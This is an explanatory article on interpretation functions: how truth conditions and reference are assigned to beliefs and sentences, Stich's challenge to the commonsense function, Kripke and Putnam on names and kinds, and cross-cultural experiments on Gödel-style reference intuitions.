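# Which interpretation function to use when attributing beliefs and meanings to a system

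## What an interpretation function is

An interpretation function is a rule that assigns to each belief state or sentence of a system the conditions under which it is true. Anyone who reports what another person thinks, or what a foreign sentence means, relies on such a rule, usually without noticing it. Under the familiar rule, someone who would sincerely say "Thales drank water" has a belief about an ancient Greek sage and a liquid, and the belief is true if the sage drank some of the liquid. This result looks obvious, but other rules are possible, and philosophers have argued since at least the 1960s about whether anything makes one of them correct. In *The Fragmentation of Reason* (1991), the American philosopher Stephen Stich also asked why anybody should care about the familiar rule in particular, even if it is the one people use. These questions arise wherever people attribute beliefs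 or meanings, whether to a neighbour, an animal or a language model.

### Content and truth conditions

A belief, unlike a headache, is about something. Suppose Mary walks to the refrigerator because she wants to drink orange juice and believes that there is some in it. The content of her belief is that there is orange juice in the refrigerator. Belief, desire, hope and fear are examples of what philosophers call propositional attitudes, which are states directed at something that can be true or false. Different attitudes can have the same content. For example, Mary may hope that there is orange juice in the refrigerator before she believes it.

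The truth condition of a belief or sentence is the way the world must be for it to be true. John's belief that Paris is north of London is true if and only if Paris is north of London. This sounds uninformative only because the same English words appear on both sides. The same kind of statement is clearly informative when we are interpreting a sentence in another language or a pattern of brain activity.

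A truth condition doesn't capture a sentence's full meaning. David Lewis, in *General Semantics* (1970), modelled a truth condition as a function that takes a possible state of the world, along with a time, a place, a speaker and so on, and returns "true" or "false". He pointed out that all tautologies then get the same function, though it would be absurd to say they all mean the same thing. The debate about interpretation functions is still mostly about truth conditions, because rival functions differ most clearly in the truth conditions they assign.

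Sounds alone do not fix a truth condition. Donald Davidson's *On Saying That* (1968) points out that "Empedokles liebt", spoken aloud, does fairly well as a sentence of either German or English. A German listener hears that Empedocles is in love, while an English listener hears "Empedocles leaped" and thinks of the legend that the Greek philosopher threw himself into the volcano Etna. The name refers to the same man in both languages, but the second word applies to those who love in German and to those who leaped in English. If the legend is false and Empedocles was in love, the same sounds are true as German and false as English. Davidson used the example against theories of indirect speech on which "Galileo said that the earth moves" relates Galileo to a sentence. Nenad Miščević's *Caring About the Truth* (1991) uses it as an example of one string that has different truth conditions under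 two interpretation functions.

### Beliefs as inner sentences

Much of the debate assumes that beliefs, like sentences, have parts. Stich starts by assuming that each particular belief is a state of someone's brain, with components that an interpreter can pair with things in the world. The language of thought hypothesis, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor revived in 1975, underlies this assumption. On this hypothesis, thinking takes place in an inner code with words and grammar, and to believe that whales are mammals is to have an inner sentence with that meaning in one's "belief box". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* explains that the phrase is a placeholder for a role rather than the name of an organ, and that a sentence is in the box if the thinker reasons from it and acts on it in combination with desires.

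One argument that thoughts have parts is that they come in families. Anyone who can think that Louise called Abdel can also think that Abdel called Louise, and a code whose parts can be rearranged would explain this. Porot and Mandelbaum (2025) report in *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* that defenders of this view now tend to treat it as a working hypothesis, one among several competitors, including mental maps, images and vectors.

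Daniel Dennett, reviewing Fodor's book, described a difficult case for the assumption. A designer of chess programs said of a rival program that "it thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark helped predict the program's play, but nothing inside the program had that content. If this is a belief, an interpreter has no inner sentence to break into parts and must get the content from the program's behavior as a whole. The standard reply is that the program conforms to a rule without representing it, so the hypothesis never required such a sentence.

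The assumption matters less than it may seem to. In *The Value of Truth* (1993), Barry Loewer adopts a version of it in replying to Stich, but notes that his argument does not depend on it. The method below needs only parts and some way of combining them. Maps have both. Pictures are a harder case, because one can't remove the redness from a picture of a red dog and keep the dog's shape, in the way one can delete "red" from the phrase "a red dog".

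If a state has parts, the interpreter first uses a reference scheme to pair them with objects, kinds and properties, then uses a rule of composition to derive the truth condition of the whole state from these pairings. In Stich's example, the scheme pairs one component of the belief about Thales with a certain ancient sage and another with H₂O, so the belief is true if and only if that sage drank H₂O. If the scheme paired the first component with some other ancient figure, the same brain state would have a different truth condition under the same rule of composition.

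The rule of composition is needed because a language with no longest sentence has infinitely many sentences, and no one could write down their truth conditions one at a time. Davidson therefore required a theory of meaning to derive the truth condition of every sentence from a finite vocabulary and a finite set of rules for combining its words.

### A toy system

Imagine a system whose whole world is a table with three objects on it: a kettle, a lamp and a radio. The system has three names, *a*, *b* and *c*, and two predicates, *F* and *G*. It forms a simple sentence by putting a predicate in front of a name, which gives six simple sentences in all. The letters are blank on purpose, since nothing about the shape of *a* suggests a kettle. Here is the reference scheme:

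- *a* refers to the kettle, *b* to the lamp and *c* to the radio.
- *F* stands for the property of being hot, and *G* for the property of being red.

The rule of composition needs only one clause for simple sentences. Write *r* for the reference scheme, *n* for any name, *P* for any predicate and *w* for any state the table might be in. Then:

*Pn* is true in *w* if and only if *r*(*n*) has the property *r*(*P*) in *w*.

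The scheme and the rule together make up the interpretation function. The facts are that the kettle is hot and red, the lamp is hot and white, and the radio is cold and black.

| Sentence | Truth condition | Truth value |
|---|---|---|
| *Fa* | The kettle is hot | True |
| *Fb* | The lamp is hot | True |
| *Fc* | The radio is hot | False |
| *Ga* | The kettle is red | True |
| *Gb* | The lamp is red | False |
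| *Gc* | The radio is red | False |

The interpretation function alone determines the truth conditions, while the truth values also depend on the table. If the lamp cools, *Fb* becomes false but its truth condition stays the same. There are six yes-or-no facts about the table (three objects, each hot or not and red or not), so it could be in any of 2⁶ = 64 states. *Fa* and *Fb* are each true in 32 of these states, but not the same 32, so their truth conditions differ even when both sentences are true.

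The interpretation function does not determine which sentences the system believes. If the system's belief box contains *Fa* and *Gc*, it has one true belief and one false one.

It matters that the scheme assigns properties, rather than lists of objects, to *F* and *G*. If *F* instead applied to the kettle and the lamp whatever their temperature, the six truth values in the table would stay the same, but *Fb* would be true however cold the lamp became. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Meaning* (2010) borrows a natural-language example from the logician W. V. Quine. If the animals with hearts ("cordates") are exactly the animals with kidneys ("renates"), the two words apply to the same animals, yet a person can believe that all cordates are cordates without having an opinion about whether all cordates are renates. Two reference schemes may therefore agree on every actual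 truth value and still attribute different beliefs.

The interpretation function needs two more clauses to handle longer sentences. The negation of a sentence is true when the sentence is not true, and a conjunction is true when both its halves are. For the table as described, "*Fa* and not *Gb*" is true. With negation and conjunction, the system can form sentences of any length, and the interpretation function covers them all.

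### Semantics and metasemantics

In the toy system, *a* refers to the kettle only because we stipulated that it does. Nobody stipulated what the parts of a human belief refer to, so we need a better explanation of why they refer to what they do.

Lewis separated the description of possible languages, as abstract systems that link symbols with aspects of the world, from the description of the psychological and social facts that make one of these systems the language of a given person or population. "Only confusion comes of mixing these two topics", he wrote. Philosophers now call the first semantics and the second metasemantics, the theory of what makes a state or word have the content it has. The encyclopedia's article on theories of meaning compares them to two jobs for an anthropologist, who might record a community's table manners or ask which facts about the community make those its manners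 rather than others.

Proper names illustrate the difference between semantics and metasemantics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (2003) describes the semantic view that a name contributes only its bearer to a sentence. This view doesn't explain what makes a particular person the bearer, so a metasemantic theory has to, perhaps by appealing to a chain of uses that leads back to an original naming.

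Hartry Field's *Tarski's Theory of Truth* (1972) showed how easy the gap is to overlook. In the 1930s the logician Alfred Tarski defined truth for formal languages without undefined semantic notions, and many philosophers concluded that truth had become scientifically respectable. Field argued that Tarski had reduced truth to what he called primitive denotation, the relation of a name to its bearer and of a predicate to the things it applies to, without explaining that relation. Tarski avoided the word "denotes" by translating each basic expression, which amounts to giving a list. Hilary Putnam's *Meaning and the Moral Sciences* gives a short example of such a list: a phrase primitively refers to a thing if and only if the phrase is "is the moon" and the thing is the moon, or the phrase is "is blue" and the thing is blue.

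Such a list may be accurate, but a wrong list has the same form. Field observed that a definition of truth for German would badly misrepresent the language if it translated "Deutschland" as "Bertrand Russell". This is plainly right, but some fact about German speakers makes it right, and neither list includes such a fact. The reference scheme for the toy system is a list of this kind.

### Determinacy, variation and justification

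Disputes about the choice of an interpretation function often run three questions together.

One question is whether the facts about a system determine which function is correct for it. Indeterminacy is the claim that they do not. Davidson, following Quine, illustrated it with a man who says there is a hippopotamus in the refrigerator. The man adds that it is roundish, has a wrinkled skin and a pleasant juice, and that he squeezes a few for breakfast. Eventually it makes more sense to take his word "hippopotamus" to mean *orange* than to credit him with astonishing beliefs about hippopotami. Between the clear cases, Davidson held, there is no way to decide, even in principle, whether the man has odd beliefs or uses his words in an odd way. He concluded that where there is one correct way of reporting what someone said, there are others that differ from it substantially, but he did not infer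 that any interpretation is as good as any other.

Whether people interpret one another by the same function is an empirical question. The Empedocles example is no evidence that they do not. A German and an English speaker may agree completely about what each other's words mean, because both take account of which language the speaker is using. Miščević remarks that schemes that assign bearers to names on different principles differ more deeply than English and Dutch do. Two people would show this deeper variation if they knew all the same facts about a speaker and still disagreed about whom a name refers to when the speaker uses it.

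Stich pressed the question of justification. The commonsense function is the one that agrees with ordinary judgements about what people think and talk about. Stich compares it with a function that pairs the last component of the Thales belief with H₂O or XYZ, where XYZ is an imaginary liquid that resembles water in every ordinary respect but has a different chemistry. A star marks the relation and the property that result from replacing the commonsense function with this one. The component refers* to H₂O or XYZ, and the belief is true* if and only if Thales drank one or the other. Stich asks whether there is good reason to want true beliefs rather than true* ones. He thinks that people inherited the commonsense function by cultural and historical accident, and that it has no special standing among its many alternatives.

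Answering one of these questions leaves the others largely open. For example, everyone in a community may hold the fork in the left hand, and this may quite definitely be the local rule, even if there is no good reason for it. Evidence that people's judgments vary would be a problem for anyone who defends the commonsense function by appeal to what "we" judge, but the facts about a given speaker could still settle what that speaker means.

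Gamester and Williams, in *Radical parochialism about reference*, make a related distinction between two arguments that start from the same observation, that radically different reference schemes can generate the same truth conditions for every sentence of a language. The first argument concludes that reference is indeterminate, which most current metasemantic theories can resist in some way. The second concludes that preferring one scheme is parochial, meaning that the preference reflects the interests of those who hold it rather than the subject matter. A reply to the first need not answer the second. Even if the facts settle that *a* refers to the kettle, it is equally a fact that *a* refers* to the lamp, where reference* is the relation given by another scheme. We would still need to explain why reference should matter more than reference*.

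## How common sense assigns contents to beliefs

Philosophers have had to reconstruct the commonsense function from ordinary judgements about particular cases, because nobody ever wrote it down. The reconstruction that Stich adopts has a causal part and a functional part. The causal part links the components of a belief to objects and kinds in the world through chains of events. The functional part assigns contents to logical words such as "and" according to how they work in inference. Stich treats this as the popular account and assumes that it fits ordinary judgement, so most of the support for it comes from other people's arguments, especially those of the American philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam.

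### From a naming to a truth condition

In the belief that Thales drank water, a component of the believer's brain state refers to Thales because a chain of people using his name leads back to him. In the simplest version of the story, the chain began when somebody named a baby who was in plain view. Other speakers and writers picked up the name from those who already used it, until it reached the person who has the belief today. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the naming "reference fixing" and the passing on of the name "reference borrowing". Borrowers need not know anything that would single Thales out, or be able to say whom they got the name from.

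Kind terms work in much the same way, except that people attach them to samples. Someone applies "water" to the stuff in a local river, and the word then covers anything of the same kind, even if nobody can yet say what makes it the same kind. Ordinary judgement can therefore be a poor guide to what such a word covers. Stich's *Some Evidence Against Narrow Causal Accounts of Belief* (1983) contrasts couches with diamonds. You learn more about what people's words apply to by asking them which pieces of furniture are couches than by asking which gemlike stones are diamonds, because the concept of a diamond "points outside itself" to facts they may not know.

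There are no samples of "and", so its content has to come from its role in inference. Suppose a system has an inner symbol ∘ that joins two sentences. Whenever it believes *A* ∘ *B*, it is ready to infer *A* and to infer *B*, and when it believes *A* and *B* separately, it is ready to infer *A* ∘ *B*. Then ∘ means "and", and the rule of composition should treat *A* ∘ *B* as a conjunction. If the system moved from *A* alone to *A* ∘ *B*, but not from *A* ∘ *B* to *A*, "or" would be a better reading. A system's inferences can only be expected to fit these patterns roughly, because real thinkers miss inferences and make bad ones.

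An example of Fodor's, which Stich borrows in *A Content Theory of Belief* (1983), suggests that inference cannot also fix the reference of names. One computer program simulates the Six Day War and another simulates a game of chess. By coincidence, the two programs are identical once compiled into machine code, so a machine running one goes through the same steps as a machine running the other. Those steps therefore don't determine whether a symbol refers to a tank division or a knight.

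Considering the system's links to its senses and movements rules out some interpretations, but Stich argues that it doesn't settle which one is right. He imagines a society that fits every newborn with tiny screens that change the colors of things. A child there who looks at a ripe tomato gets a green image and, if we fill in the story suitably, comes to believe that the tomato is red. To attribute that belief correctly, an interpreter has to know what the child's states are connected to beyond the screens.

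### Kripke's case against descriptions

The main rival to the causal story about names is descriptivism, which goes back to Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell. On this view, a name refers to whatever uniquely fits the description that the speaker associates with it. One speaker may think of David Cameron as the British prime minister who called the Brexit referendum, while Samantha Cameron thinks of him as her husband, and both descriptions fit the same man. Descriptivism also explains how "Hesperus is Phosphorus" can be informative even though both names refer to Venus: someone can learn from it that one planet fits two descriptions.

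Kripke, in lectures published in 1972, objected that names and descriptions behave differently in talk about what might have happened. David Cameron might not have called a referendum. But if his name meant "the prime minister who called the referendum", this would mean that in some possible situation the prime minister who called the referendum did not call it, which is impossible. A descriptivist can accept this argument about what names mean and say that the description only picks out the actual Cameron, and that the name then stands for him in every possible situation. But the descriptivist then loses the neat explanation of why "Hesperus is Phosphorus" is informative.

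Kripke's example of the physicist Richard Feynman is harder for descriptivists to answer, because it concerns how a name gets its bearer. Many people know only that Feynman was a physicist, which doesn't distinguish him from thousands of others. Yet even someone who has just overheard the name can ask "Who is Feynman?" and be asking about Feynman. P. F. Strawson had allowed speakers to rely on the descriptions that experts associate with a name. This handles the example, but then speakers may have no special knowledge of whom they are talking about. A descriptivist could also say that "Feynman" means "whoever the person I heard this name from was talking about", but this just puts the causal chain inside the description.

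Feynman's case suggests that a speaker can refer without an identifying description. The biblical story of Jonah, as Miščević retells it from Stich, suggests that fitting the description is not enough either. Suppose the man who first bore the name never went near a great fish, and another man, Samues, did everything in the story. On a causal scheme, which traces the name back to its first bearer, "Jonah was a Moabite" is true if and only if that first bearer was a Moabite, while on a descriptive scheme it is true if and only if Samues was. Someone who thinks the story is a false legend about Jonah, rather than an accurate report about Samues, is following the causal scheme. It is an empirical question how many people think this.

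These judgements count more clearly against descriptions than for causal chains. Kripke himself noticed that someone who has heard of Napoleon may give the name to a pet. In the encyclopedia's version, the pet is a hedgehog. Its name has a causal history that goes back to eighteenth-century France, but its owner is not talking about the general. The speaker's intention to start a new use seems to make the difference. The causal theorist therefore has to say which links pass on reference, and nobody has found a simple way to do so.

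### Twin Earth

Putnam's thought experiment in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975) extends the point of the Feynman case from names to kind terms. Putnam imagines a distant planet exactly like Earth, except that its rivers and taps contain an imaginary liquid, XYZ, instead of H₂O. Each of us has a duplicate there, and before modern chemistry nobody on either planet could have told the liquids apart. Putnam judged that in 1750 the word "water" referred to H₂O when an Earthling said it and to XYZ when the Earthling's duplicate said it.

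Putnam was attacking two assumptions that many philosophers held together, that knowing the meaning of a word consists in being in a certain inner state and that the meaning of a word determines what it refers to. If the duplicates are in the same inner state but their words refer to different liquids, at least one of these assumptions is false. The thought experiment also shows why the commonsense function pairs a component of the Thales belief with H₂O alone, rather than with H₂O or XYZ. Thales and his successors applied their words to samples of H₂O, and it makes no difference that XYZ would have fooled them.

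Tyler Burge extended this argument from words to beliefs. As Dierig recounts in *Twin-Earth Externalism Revisited*, Burge imagines that an Earthling, Oscar, assents to "There is water within one kilometer" and thereby expresses a belief about water. Oscar's duplicate assents to the same sentence but expresses a belief about a different liquid. Stich makes a similar argument about names in *Narrow Content Meets Fat Syntax* (2011), using a duplicate of himself who says "Eisenhower played golf". The duplicate's belief is about another statesman in a remote part of the universe, so it could be false even if Stich's own belief is true.

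Stich found that people outside philosophy often had no clear opinion about such outlandish cases, so he built an ordinary one. In it, the plant that American grocers call "chicory" is called "endive" by British grocers, and vice versa. John, an American, and Robin, an Englishman, know almost nothing about either plant, but each has heard that "chicory" is bitter and says so when he turns down a salad. Most of the people Stich asked were strongly inclined to say that the two men have different beliefs, but also had a weaker inclination to say that they have the same one. When he asked how they would report in Chinese what Robin believes, almost all chose the Chinese word for endive. The poll was informal, and its main interest is that many people felt both inclinations at once.

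To deal with these cases, philosophers distinguish broad content, which depends partly on the thinker's surroundings, from narrow content, which does not (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Narrow Mental Content*, 2002). John and Robin may share a narrow content even though their broad contents differ. In *Content for psychology*, Carruthers accepts broad content for some everyday purposes but thinks the case for using it in psychology is weak. Hewson reports experiments in which ordinary people seemed to favor a narrow notion of belief. Interpretation functions deal with broad content, because only broad content determines a truth condition.

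### A mixed and partial function

In a passage that Miščević quotes from *The Fragmentation of Reason*, Stich calls the commonsense interpretation function "something of a hodge-podge". People attach names to things in various ways. Parents name a baby in front of them, but an astronomer can name a planet that nobody has seen by describing its effect on another planet's orbit. People pass names on through conversation, print and rumor, but naming a hedgehog after a general does not count as passing on the general's name. Stich thinks that the acceptable ways of attaching and transmitting a name have no natural property in common and are united only by the fact that we accept their results.

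Stich's earlier work contains an example of how irregular the results can be. Boris A. Nogoodnik, a Soviet agent, attacks an American spy and leaves clues that incriminate an émigré, Boris B. Nogoodnik. Before dying, the spy recognizes his attacker and whispers to an FBI man, Edgar, that Boris Nogoodnik did it. Edgar has never heard of either Boris. He follows the clues, learns where the émigré lives, what he drives and what he smokes, and waits outside his house. Edgar got the name from the dying man, who was talking about Boris A., but Stich judges that Edgar believes Boris B. is the killer and refers to Boris B. when he uses the name. The information Edgar has gathered therefore counts for more than the causal chain behind the name, which is the reverse of the Jonah case.

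This is good evidence that no simple rule fits our judgements, but it doesn't prove that the judgements have nothing in common. There might be a more complicated theory of when information overrides history. Stich bases his conclusion on philosophers' failure to find such a theory and on the number of exceptions they met while looking.

The function is also partial in the mathematical sense, meaning it has no output for some inputs. *Evaluating Cognitive Strategies* (1991), Stich's reply to his critics, describes two ways this can happen. The elements of a state may lack the right sort of causal connection to the world, as a symbol would if it appeared in someone's brain through a random accident. Or the system may build complex states out of simple ones by methods that are not closely related to ours, so that we have no rule of composition to apply. In either case the function assigns no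 truth condition, so the state is neither true nor false. Stich thinks some system of such states might still serve its owner extremely well, which matters to his later argument about the value of true belief.

### Belief reports as judgements of similarity

In *A Content Theory of Belief* (1983), Stich had approached the same practice by asking what we do when we say that someone believes something. He borrows Davidson's idea that in a report such as "Andrea believes that lead floats on mercury", the word "that" points to the words after it, much as a storyteller might say "the sergeant went like that" and make a gesture. The speaker briefly acts the part of someone who sincerely asserts that lead floats on mercury. In doing so, the speaker claims that Andrea is in a belief state similar to the one that would have been chiefly responsible for that assertion if the speaker had made it sincerely.

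Stich names three main ways in which belief states can be similar. Two beliefs have causal-pattern similarity if they interact in similar ways with perception, other mental states and behavior. They have ideological similarity if they belong to similar networks of beliefs. They have reference similarity if the words the believers would use to express them refer to the same things. The causal chains discussed on the previous pages matter only for reference similarity, which also depends on other influences, such as how the believer's community uses a word.

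The context determines how much each respect counts. Suppose two quiz show producers want to stop a little girl named Alice from winning the grand prize, and one suggests asking her what *E* equals in Einstein's equation. The other might naturally object, "She knows that." But if we needed someone to solve a physics problem, we would hesitate to say that Alice believes that *E* = *mc*², because she knows almost nothing else about physics.

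Stich's best-known example is Mrs. T, a somewhat idealized version of a woman who worked for his family when he was a child. As a young woman she followed politics closely, and the assassination of President William McKinley in 1901 shocked her. In her seventies she began to lose her memory, although her reasoning seemed as sharp as ever. Some weeks before her death, she could still answer that McKinley had been assassinated if someone asked what happened to him, but she couldn't say whether he was alive or dead, what an assassination is, or whether she herself had died.

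Almost everyone Stich asked said that she no longer believed that McKinley was assassinated. He used this judgement against theories that classify a belief only by its potential effects. On such a theory, if the illness only erased her other memories, she still had the same belief, because it would interact with those memories normally if somebody restored them. On the similarity account, her state became less and less like ours as her other memories disappeared, and she didn't stop believing on any particular day.

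A change of context can reverse our judgement about whether Mrs. T believes that McKinley was assassinated. Imagine that she sees her husband apparently suffering electric shocks. The experimenter tells her that the red button will stop them if McKinley was assassinated, and the green button if he was not. She rushes to the red button. Stich finds it almost impossible not to say that she does this because she believes that McKinley was assassinated, since we are now interested in how her mental state guides her choice. This judgement is less secure than the first, because one could say instead that she matched the experimenter's words to a sentence she could still repeat.

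The example also exposes a tension between Stich's two accounts. Mrs. T's memory loss did not break the causal chain connecting her use of "McKinley" to the president, so a strictly causal function would still pair her state with him and could still assign it its old truth condition. If the similarity account is right about ordinary judgement, the causal account leaves something out. A defender of the causal account can reply that her state was still true if and only if McKinley was assassinated, and that we hesitate to say "she believes that McKinley was assassinated" only because listeners would expect her to know much more.

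There are two natural objections to using similarity to explain how we attribute beliefs. The first is that similarity comes in degrees, and believing something doesn't seem to. Stich answers that being a couch doesn't seem to either, yet one could line up a series of objects that gradually become less couchlike. The second is that judgements of similarity are vague, while some belief reports are so precise that changing a single word makes them false. But judgements of similarity can be strict in some contexts. A casual visitor to a gallery who calls two portraits similar means it loosely, whereas an expert who says the same of a Rembrandt and a forgery after examining them under a microscope would not say it if the forger had left out the earrings.

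The comparison starts from the person making the report, so the result depends on who that is. The anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard reported that the Nuer, a people of East Africa, believe that a cucumber in certain rituals is an ox. To make sense of this, English speakers must imagine sincerely saying that a cucumber is an ox. The easiest way to do that is to imagine that they have gone mad, which is why the Nuer can at first seem irrational. Readers who learn more about Nuer life may manage to imagine a consistent set of beliefs that includes the statement, and the Nuer then seem less irrational. But these imagined beliefs are so unlike the readers' own that no English sentence seems quite right for any of them. Stich concludes that common sense gives no stable answer here, because it developed for dealings between people who are much alike. On his account, another Nuer could report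 the belief without this difficulty.

If this is correct, common sense supplies a family of interpretation functions rather than a single one. These functions vary with the ascriber and the context, and the attributions they produce are often a matter of degree. In *Replies to Critics*, Stich still describes the 1983 account as making attributions vague, context sensitive and relative to the observer, but he no longer trusts the evidence for it, which consisted of his own intuitions and those of a few colleagues and graduate students.

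### Can a messy concept pick out something real?

One can accept nearly all of this and still hold that belief reports describe a real relation between thinkers and the world. When Stich was writing, the Soviet Union was more like Canada in climate and more like Cuba in its political system. The topic of conversation determines which comparison a speaker is making, but not whether it is correct. Similarly, once the context has settled which similarities matter, facts about Mrs. T determine whether her state has them.

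A complicated analysis also doesn't show that there is nothing worth talking about. Miščević compares truth to health. A biologist might analyze health into a long description of what each organ should be doing. If most people heard that description and were asked whether they cared about it, they would be puzzled or say no, but they would still care about their health. The description and the word "health" can apply to the same condition, even though only the word makes its importance obvious.

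In 1983 Stich argued that commonsense content was unsuitable for a science of behavior. He later conceded that research on biases in judgement, and on how children come to understand other minds, appears to use it and is flourishing, which he called a puzzle. He also warned that these sciences may turn out to use a different notion of content from the everyday one. If they do use the everyday notion, then it tracks something that helps explain what people do, despite being vague. This would not answer the charge of parochialism, because rival interpretation functions also pick out real relations.

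## Whether people share the same judgements about reference

If ordinary people disagree about whom a name refers to, more than one interpretation function could count as the commonsense one. Philosophers long relied on their own and their colleagues' judgements, and almost all of them agreed with Kripke about his cases. In *Semantics, Cross-Cultural Style* (2004), Machery, Mallon and colleagues, including Stich, instead asked students in the United States and Hong Kong for their judgements.

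### The Gödel experiment

The team adapted a story that Kripke used against descriptivism. John learned in college that Gödel proved a famous theorem, the incompleteness of arithmetic, and he has heard nothing else about Gödel. In the story, a man called Schmidt actually proved the theorem, and his friend Gödel got hold of the manuscript and took the credit. When John uses the name "Gödel", is he talking about the person who really proved the theorem or the person who stole it?

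The first answer fits the descriptive theory of names, since Schmidt matches what John believes about Gödel. The second fits the causal theory, since John's use of the name traces back to the thief. The answers give John's sentences different truth conditions. For example, his sentence "Gödel proved the theorem" is true on the descriptive theory and false on the causal theory.

The team expected a cultural difference because the psychologist Richard Nisbett and others had found that East Asians tend to classify things by similarity and Westerners by causes. The final sample was 31 Western students at Rutgers University and 41 Chinese students at the University of Hong Kong, all of whom read the stories in English. Each student answered two Gödel-type questions, one about a Chinese astronomer, Tsu Ch'ung Chih. Each causal answer scored one point, so scores ran from 0 to 2. The Rutgers students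 averaged 1.13 and the Hong Kong students 0.63, a gap of about 0.6 standard deviations.

The students also answered two questions modelled on the Jonah case, in which a legend grows around a real person until nothing in it is true of him. The averages on these questions, 1.23 and 1.32, did not differ significantly. Machery and colleagues suggested that the stories may have been too long and complicated, or that both groups were reluctant to say that a speaker was talking about nobody.

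The differences within each group were large too. The standard deviations on the Gödel questions were 0.88 at Rutgers and 0.84 in Hong Kong. If everyone in a group had had the same chance of giving a causal answer each time, the standard deviations would have been about 0.7. The higher figures suggest that many students answered both stories the same way, and that some of the disagreement was therefore between people with fairly settled leanings.

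### Children, replications and the pooled results

Li, Liu and colleagues tested 40 American and 30 Chinese children, aged about seven, and 47 adults in each country in *What is in a name?*. In one of their stories, a dog called Max wins a race and runs away. The announcer mistakenly tells the newspapers that the winner was Pickles, who came second, and this is all anyone later learns about Pickles. A girl, Emily, then says that Pickles was the dog that won. Participants were asked whether she was right. "No" counts as the causal answer, because the dog actually named Pickles lost.

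Americans of both ages gave this answer more often than Chinese participants did. College courses in science or philosophy are unlikely to have produced a difference that exists by age seven. The researchers also worried that Chinese participants might count the officially declared winner as the winner. So they gave adults four new stories about acts that do not depend on a declaration, such as baking a cake, and the gap widened.

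Other attempts to repeat the original result have had mixed outcomes. *Individual and Cross-Cultural Differences in Semantic Intuitions* (2016) confirmed the difference while examining several possible distortions in the materials. FORRT's *Semantics, cross-cultural style*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one failed replication, by Cova and colleagues, and one mixed result, by Islam and Baggio. *US-China differences in cognition and perception across 12 tasks* also included the reference task, and *Cross-cultural variation and perspectivalism* (Li, 2023) cites that project as an independent replication.

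*Intuitions About the Reference of Proper Names* (van Dongen, Colombo and colleagues, 2020) combined 13 studies with 4,691 participants. The table gives its pooled estimates and the results of the individual experiments.

| Task | Causal answers, Westerners | Causal answers, East Asians |
|---|---|---|
| Gödel story, students, 2004 | 58% | 29% |
| Dog race and a similar story, seven-year-olds | 60% | 37% |
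| The same two stories, adults | 65% | 48% |
| Four new stories, adults | 90% | 34% |
| Pooled: close replications of the Gödel questions | 55% | 36% |
| Pooled: all types of story | 58% | 50% |

In the close replications, Westerners were 1.36 times as likely as East Asians to give the causal answer, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.20 to 1.54. The ratio in the next such study should fall within a wider range, from 1.03 to 1.80, so a new study could easily find almost no difference. Results varied a good deal between studies, and van Dongen and colleagues found no design feature that consistently explained why. When they left out the Gödel stories, the cultural difference disappeared.

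The pooled figures suggest roughly how often people disagree within and across cultures. Two randomly chosen Westerners have about a 50% chance of disagreeing on a Gödel question, two East Asians about 46%, and one of each about 51%. Knowing where two people come from therefore tells us very little about whether they will agree. Li and colleagues likewise found Chinese speakers who gave only causal answers, English speakers who gave only descriptive ones, and many people who gave both.

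### What the Gödel question measures

The question "Who is John talking about?" has more than one natural reading. Suppose a man sees Anna across the street, mistakes her for her sister Ruth and says "Ruth has a new coat". The name refers to Ruth, but in another sense the man is talking about Anna. Philosophers call Ruth the semantic referent and Anna the speaker's referent. John might similarly use "Gödel" intending to talk about whoever proved the theorem. A student could then choose Schmidt while accepting that the name itself refers to Gödel.

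Kirk Ludwig, Max Deutsch and Richard Heck have pressed this objection. *The Origin of Cross-Cultural Differences in Referential Intuitions* (Li 2021) reports that in Heck's informal classroom test, 38 of 39 people responded to what the speaker was trying to get across. Li calls this striking but wants a larger, controlled version. Asking whether a statement is true, as in the dog race, avoids the phrase "talking about" but may not remove the problem, because a charitable listener can still judge Emily by what she was trying to say.

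Justin Sytsma and Jonathan Livengood noticed a related ambiguity. The question doesn't specify whether to take the point of view of John, who thinks that Gödel discovered the theorem, or of the reader, who knows that Gödel didn't. They tried several wordings on Americans. With the original wording, 39% gave the causal answer. This fell to 22% when they asked whom John thinks he is talking about, and rose to about 74% when they asked whom the reader would take John to be talking about and spelled out what John did not know. Changing the wording thus shifted Americans' answers by more than the usual gap between Americans and East Asians.

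Sytsma and others then gave the same range of wordings to Japanese speakers, and the share of causal answers stayed between 30% and 40% throughout. This seemed to show that the ambiguity does not explain the cultural difference. Li doubted that the new wordings had removed the ambiguity, and later ran experiments that specified the point of view more clearly. If the question left the point of view open, Chinese participants tended to answer from the misinformed speaker's and Americans from their own, but Li reports that the two groups gave matching answers once it was specified. Many of the Chinese participants who had said that Emily was right explained that she was right "as far as she knows".

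Michael Devitt, who defends the causal theory, thinks the Chinese participants were excusing Emily because she could not have known the truth. Li replies that this is nearly the same explanation, since nobody can excuse Emily without considering what she knew. On either account, much of the cultural difference would be in how people judge a misinformed speaker, and the two groups might still use the same interpretation function for names.

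Language seems less likely to be the cause. Barry Lam suggested that the Hong Kong students had misunderstood how names worked in the English stories, but Machery et al. (2010) responded with new evidence that the use of English was not responsible. *Definite Descriptions and the Alleged East-West Variation* argues that the translated questions were ambiguous because Chinese and Japanese have no articles like "the", and reports two experiments suggesting that Japanese speakers may agree with English speakers once the ambiguity is removed. This could explain some of the later results but not the original one, because the Hong Kong students were tested in English.

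It is also unclear which description John associates with the name. Ding and Liu distinguish descriptions of brute facts, such as who proved the theorem, from descriptions of social facts, such as who gets the credit for it. If John thinks of Gödel as the man famous for the theorem, then the thief fits the description, and a descriptivist would also predict the supposedly causal answer. Ding and Liu found that this ambiguity changed the proportion of people who count as agreeing with Kripke, but they did not dispute the difference between cultures. D'Agruma (2024) criticizes their account in *Social facts, circularity and causal-historical connections in experimental semantics*.

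In *Semantics, Cross-Category Style*, Toorman and Haukioja tested the method itself by replacing names with invented words for tools and games. A tool's kind plausibly depends on its function rather than on a chain of uses leading back to a first sample. In one story, students learn that a "magnometer" measures magnetic fields, but the instruments actually measure the spectrum of light. If the method works, people should give few "causal" answers about such words.

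In an experiment with 1,193 British recruits, 150 of whom failed an attention check, most answers were supposedly causal in ten of the twelve tool and game versions. Participants may simply have been repeating what the story told them. If they answered that way because people also borrow words for tools from earlier speakers, the method would reveal nothing special about names.

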